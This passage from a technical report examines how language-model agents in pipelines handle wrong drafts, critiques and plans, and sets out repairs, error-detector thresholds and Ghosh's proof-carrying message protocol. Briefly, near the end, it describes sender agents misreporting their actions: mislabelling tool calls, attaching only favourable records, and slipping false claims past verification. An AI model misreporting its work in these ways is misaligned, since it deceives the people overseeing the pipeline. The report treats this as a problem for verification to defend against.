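Telling receivers to trust their own evidence did little to stop wrong messages from misleading them. Gong and colleagues added the line "the evidence above takes precedence over the draft" to the prompts of three receivers that could answer the questions correctly alone. GPT-4o mini gave up 16 of its 64 right answers with the line and 17 without it. DeepSeek gave up 7 of 64 with the line and 10 without it, and Kimi gave up 4 of 70 with it and 3 without it. The samples are too small to rule out a modest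 benefit, but most of the losses remained.

The prompt for BIRD, the database-query benchmark, already included a warning to every receiver that the draft might be wrong and an instruction to correct it if necessary. BIRD still had the highest rate of lost answers of the five benchmarks, so the warning and instruction were evidently not enough.

Instructions work better when they specify which source to use. Most of the models in Jeripity Venkata's retrieval experiments switched sources almost completely when told to use only the document or only their own knowledge. An instruction to prefer the evidence in a conflict is harder to follow, because the receiver must first detect the conflict and work out what the evidence implies. A developer who knows that the policy lookup is nearly always right should therefore tell the writer to use that field rather than to weigh its sources carefully.

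### Changing how the message arrives

In the standard mathematics pipeline, the solver received the reviewer's comments in a separate advice field. Yang and colleagues tried placing them in the solver's working context, next to the current answer. The table compares this change with the standard pipeline, the forced acknowledgement and a version that allowed more rounds of review. The uptake figures come from the paper's main text, which has none for the version with more rounds.

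| Version of the pipeline | Right at first submission | Right in the end | Uptake | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8% | 85.2% | 33.6% | 400,000 |
| Forced acknowledgement | 71.0% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 402,000 |
| Critique in the working context | 74.5% | 86.3% | 22.7% | 422,000 |
| More rounds of review | 74.8% | 86.3% | – | 557,000 |

With the critique moved, the pipeline solved about 46 more problems than the standard pipeline and used about 5% more tokens. Adding rounds of review gave the same final accuracy but used 39% more tokens. The extra rounds also raised the share of false alarms that turned a right answer into a wrong one from 8.3% to 18.3%.

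It is less clear whether moving the critique made the solver pay more attention to it. Yang and colleagues emphasise that uptake was higher than with forced acknowledgement, but uptake was still well below the standard pipeline's 33.6%. The repair rate was also slightly lower, at 4.4% compared with 5.1%.

Each version of the pipeline produces its own answers and critiques, so accuracy could rise while uptake fell. If the new layout helped the solver fix easy problems early, the remaining correct critiques would concern harder ones. The researchers suggest a similar explanation. A cleaner test would present the same wrong answers, each paired with a correct critique, in each layout and count how many the solver fixes.

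A plan at the top of a prompt may lose influence as file contents and error messages accumulate below it, so Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan for fixing software bugs every five steps. They report that all four models resolved more issues with the reminders, and that the improvement held when they counted only issues whose outcome was the same in three runs with the standard plan.

With reminders, compliance with the plan rose only for DeepSeek-V3, averaging 0.85 in successful runs and 0.83 in failed ones. Adding a summary step to the plan instead left its compliance close to the usual level, at 0.81 in successful runs and 0.78 in failed ones. The other three models resolved more issues without following the plan's phases more closely.

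Liu and colleagues credit the reminders with keeping agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories. Their compliance score doesn't measure wasted effort, so it would not capture much of that benefit. But the study did not test inserting unrelated text every five steps, so part of the gain could come from the interruption rather than the plan.

Each reminder adds only a short plan to the prompt. The main risk is repeating a bad plan, which can do more harm than having no plan. Liu and colleagues also suggest monitoring the agent and sending a reminder only when it departs from the plan in a harmful way, though they did not test this.

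### Training the receiver

Somov and colleagues also trained the two models to follow edited structures, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred response more likely. Here the preferred response gave the decision that the edited structure implied, and the rejected one kept the original decision.

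The follow score below is the same measure as in the table of prompts.

| Task | Qwen: follow score | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: follow score | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 52% → 73% | 30% → 30% | 27% → 29% | 17% → 34% |
| Fact-checking | 31% → 29% | 63% → 92% | 26% → 29% | 72% → 71% |
| Table queries | 19% → 26% | 46% → 79% | 17% → 18% | 46% → 76% |
| Code traces | 30% → 37% | 46% → 59% | 22% → 34% | 24% → 49% |

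Training helped more reliably than stronger wording. It raised the follow score in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Qwen on fact-checking, the smallest dataset, where the score fell by 2 points.

Qwen's 21-point gain on grading, the largest, again came mostly from greater consistency before the edit. After training, its grades matched its own checklists in 86% of cases, up from 63%. Among those cases, the share in which the grade also followed the edit rose only from about 83% to 85%. Llama's improvement on code traces is better evidence that a model learned to follow edits, because the corresponding share rose from about 69% to 83%.

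After training, Qwen's fact-checking decisions matched its own unedited checklists in 93% of cases. When the researchers edited those checklists, it followed only about 31% of the edits, down from 43% before training. Its accuracy had risen to 92% by then, and a model that judges claims this well directly may have little need for a checklist.

Training has two drawbacks that the table doesn't show. It requires a model whose weights the developer can adjust, and it may teach the model to follow wrong messages as well as right ones. In these experiments, the preferred response was the one the edited structure implied, even when the researchers had put errors into it. Nobody tested whether the trained models became more likely to give up a right answer because of another agent's mistake. A developer could reduce that risk by adding training examples in which independent evidence contradicts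 the message and the preferred response is a conflict report.

When a fixed rule determines the decision from the message, having a tool apply the rule removes most of the gap without any training. For a simple field, an ordinary program can do even better by inserting the value directly into the reply.

### Pointing to the error

The repairs so far are meant to make the receiver follow the message more closely, which is harmful when the message is wrong. Gong and colleagues tested several ways to recover the right answers that receivers lost because of wrong drafts.

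One repair was to warn the receiver about the specific error in the message, naming the wrong answer and the piece of evidence that contradicted it. This warning produced the largest gains, which were statistically significant on BIRD (p = 0.003) and LBMusique (p = 0.016). A general warning that the message might contain errors helped less, and a warning about an invented error didn't help at all.

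The receivers were therefore responding to the content of the warning, not just becoming more careful. But the researchers knew the right answers when they wrote the specific warnings, so these gains are an upper limit. In a working pipeline, something else would first have to find the wrong claim and the evidence against it, which is most of the receiver's work.

### Removing the message or replacing the receiver

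A cruder approach is to delete the wrong draft and let the receiver answer from its evidence, or to give the question to a different receiver that never sees the draft. The table shows the effects on accuracy, in percentage points, for questions where the draft was wrong. GPT-4o mini was both the sender and the original receiver.

| Benchmark | Wrong drafts | Removing the draft | Also replacing the receiver | Total |
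|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 92 | +10.9 | +10.9 | +21.7 |
| LBMusique | 70 | +6.7 | +24.1 | +30.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 16 | +1.7 | +22.3 | +24.0 |

Replacing the receiver helped at least as much as removing the draft, and usually much more. Much of the improvement came from using better models. When Gong and colleagues tried eight replacement models on BIRD, each model's accuracy when working alone explained 77% of the variation in how much it recovered.

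A different model could also help without being much better. GPT-4.1 mini scored 44.0% alone, almost the same as GPT-4o mini's 43.3%, but it raised accuracy on the wrong drafts by 17.4 points, compared with 10.9 points when GPT-4o mini answered again without the draft. This is partly because GPT-4o mini, as the sender, had already got all 92 questions wrong, so another copy of it was likely to get them wrong too. The same would be true in any pipeline that uses one model for both roles, which is a good reason to use a different model for the second attempt. The second model can come from the same company, as GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini are both OpenAI models.

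### How accurate an error detector must be

Deleting every draft would be a mistake, because correct drafts help. On questions where the draft was correct, removing it lowered accuracy by 20.7 points on BIRD and 25.4 points on 2WikiMultihopQA. A developer therefore needs a detector that flags drafts likely to be wrong, and removing the flagged drafts helps only if enough of them are wrong.

Let *p* be the detector's precision, the share of flagged messages that are wrong. Let *g* be the average gain from removing a wrong message and *h* the average loss from removing a right one. The average effect of removing a flagged message is

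*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

This is positive when

*p* > *h* ÷ (*g* + *h*)

For BIRD, the threshold is 20.7 ÷ (10.9 + 20.7), or about 66%. For 2WikiMultihopQA, it is 25.4 ÷ (1.7 + 25.4), or about 94%. The second figure is much less certain because its *g* comes from only 16 wrong drafts. If the true gain were 10 points instead of 1.7, the threshold would be 72%.

Gong and colleagues also tested a real detector, so the formula can be checked. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify whether each draft's conclusion was probably wrong, given the receiver's evidence. The thresholds for LBMusique and for replacing the receiver are not in the paper, but they can be calculated from its average results on wrong drafts and on all drafts.

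| | BIRD | LBMusique | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's precision | 92% | 81% | 35% |
| Precision needed to remove the draft | 66% | 74% | 94% |
| Change in accuracy after removal (points) | +6.0 | +1.4 | −1.2 |
| Precision needed to also replace the receiver | 37% | 18% | 33% |
| Change in accuracy after both (points) | +9.3 | +7.5 | +2.7 |

The formula correctly predicts whether accuracy rises or falls in all six cases, but is less accurate about the size of the change. For removal on BIRD, it implies a gain of about 3.4 points over the whole benchmark, while the actual gain was 6.0, possibly because a detector tends to catch the errors that the evidence contradicts most clearly, which are also the easiest for a receiver to fix. With only 120 to 160 questions per benchmark, chance could also account for much of the difference.

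The detector's precision was low on 2WikiMultihopQA largely because few of the drafts there were wrong. It wrongly flagged 13 of the 104 right drafts (12.5%), not much worse than 5 of 58 (9%) on BIRD. But it found only 7 of the 16 wrong drafts, so its false alarms outnumbered the errors it caught. To reach 94% precision while still finding those 7, it would have had to flag none of the right drafts. Removal therefore becomes harder to justify as the sender makes fewer mistakes.

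A control further weakens the case for removing the draft. Running the same receiver again on the flagged questions raised accuracy by 4.7 points on BIRD, so most of the 6-point gain from removal may come from the second attempt. On LBMusique, running it again did exactly as well as removal. Having the receiver answer before reviewing the draft did about as well as hiding the draft. Two established checking methods gained at most 0.7 points on BIRD.

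Replacing the receiver has a lower threshold because a better receiver loses less when a correct draft is removed. It also takes more compute, since the pipeline must run the detector on every message and a second model on every flagged one (61 of 150 questions on BIRD). If the replacement is much better than the original receiver, the developer should also test whether it could do the whole job. On LBMusique, replacing the receiver and removing the draft raised accuracy by 9.7 points when done on every question and by 7.5 points when done only on flagged ones.

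These thresholds apply only to receivers with good evidence of their own. If the refund writer can't see the policy page, removing a correct record leaves it guessing 30 days, so *h* is very large. Removing a wrong record gains almost nothing, because the guess is wrong too. The threshold is then close to 100%, and the pipeline should send a doubtful record back for another lookup instead of deleting it.

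### Proof-carrying messages

A detector estimates whether a message is wrong. Proof-carrying messages, which Ghosh proposed in October 2026, instead let a receiver check certain claims about what the sender did. The protocol relies on a signer, a separate service that records the sender's tool calls and holds the keys for signing messages. In Ghosh's example of a $120 refund on order 81, the protocol checks the sender's claim that a person named Alice approved it:

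1. **Recording.** Before each tool call, the agent asks the signer for permission. The signer allows the call, refuses it or asks a person, and records the decision and any approval.
2. **Marking the source.** If a trusted service runs the call, that service reports the result to the signer. If the agent runs the call itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own word.
3. **Sealing the log.** The signer hashes each record, which turns it into a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. It combines these codes in pairs until a single code represents the whole log, and signs that code. The agent cannot write to the log.
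4. **Sending.** The agent attaches the records that support its claim, along with the codes needed to show that they belong to the signed log. A log of a million records requires only about 20 codes for each one. The signer checks the agent's identity, adds the time and a random number, and signs the whole message.
5. **Checking.** The receiver's software verifies the signatures and records without contacting the signer. It marks each claim proven, unproven or failed, and refuses a message that it has already accepted.

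The software never counts a claim as proven if the only evidence is the agent's own report. It also checks what a person approved, because agents name their own calls. An agent could label a call "refund-81-approved" when the call only read a file.

A message can carry permission in a similar way. If Alice approves refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for the next hour, an agent allowed to delegate that permission can pass it on with a lower limit or a shorter time, but can't increase either.

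A typical message is between 2 and 12 kilobytes, depending on its claims, and takes about a millisecond to verify. The larger burden is running a signer that the agents cannot control and sending important tool calls through trusted services. The guarantees fail if an attacker takes over the signer.

Developers also have to decide what to do with unproven claims. In Ghosh's test, the software accepted 10 of the 712 false messages outright and let through another 76 with the false claim marked unproven. A pipeline that ignored the mark would accept all 86, or about 12%. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, so attackers may find kinds of falsehood that the test leaves out.

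A proven claim can still be out of date. The policy agent could prove that it fetched the shop's policy page last week, when the return window was still 30 days. The protocol also can't prove that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which records to attach. A sender that looked up the policy twice could show only the first result.

None of this makes the receiving agent follow the message, because an ordinary program does the checking and the language model then reads the message like any other text. Ghosh's experiments measured which messages the software accepted, not what a model did with them afterwards.

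For some actions, a developer can make the verdict binding in code. For example, a payment service could refuse any refund that lacks a proven approval. That protects the shop's money, but it can't correct a wrong return period in an email, so the writer still needs an edit test.

### Choosing a repair and confirming that it worked

Each test in the table should use the same cases before and after the repair. It should also include cases where the original behaviour was right, so that the developer can see whether fixing one failure has caused another.

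| Diagnosed failure | Repair to try | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The message never reached the receiver | Fix the program that assembles the input | Find the message in the logged input, then edit it and see whether the output changes |
| The receiver uses its prior instead of a correct field | State in plain text that it must use the field, insert the value by program, or train the receiver | The follow rate rises on the same edited records, and the receiver still reports conflicts with the policy page |
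| The receiver uses the message but miscalculates | Hand the final computation to a tool | The tool receives the edited values, and accuracy on unedited cases doesn't fall |
| The executor drifts away from a sound plan | Repeat the plan every few steps | More tasks succeed than with unrelated text at the same intervals, and the trace contains every binding step |
| The solver keeps a wrong answer after a correct critique | Put the critique next to the current answer, or change the solver | More answers become right on a saved set of wrong answers and critiques, and a critique of a different answer has less effect |
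| The receiver gives up a right answer for a wrong message | Flag doubtful messages and give those cases to a different receiver without the message | Accuracy rises over all messages, right and wrong, by more than it does when the same receiver simply runs again |
| The sender makes false claims about what it did | Require proof-carrying messages, and block important actions that rest on unproven claims | The software catches planted false claims, including outdated ones, and still accepts honest messages |
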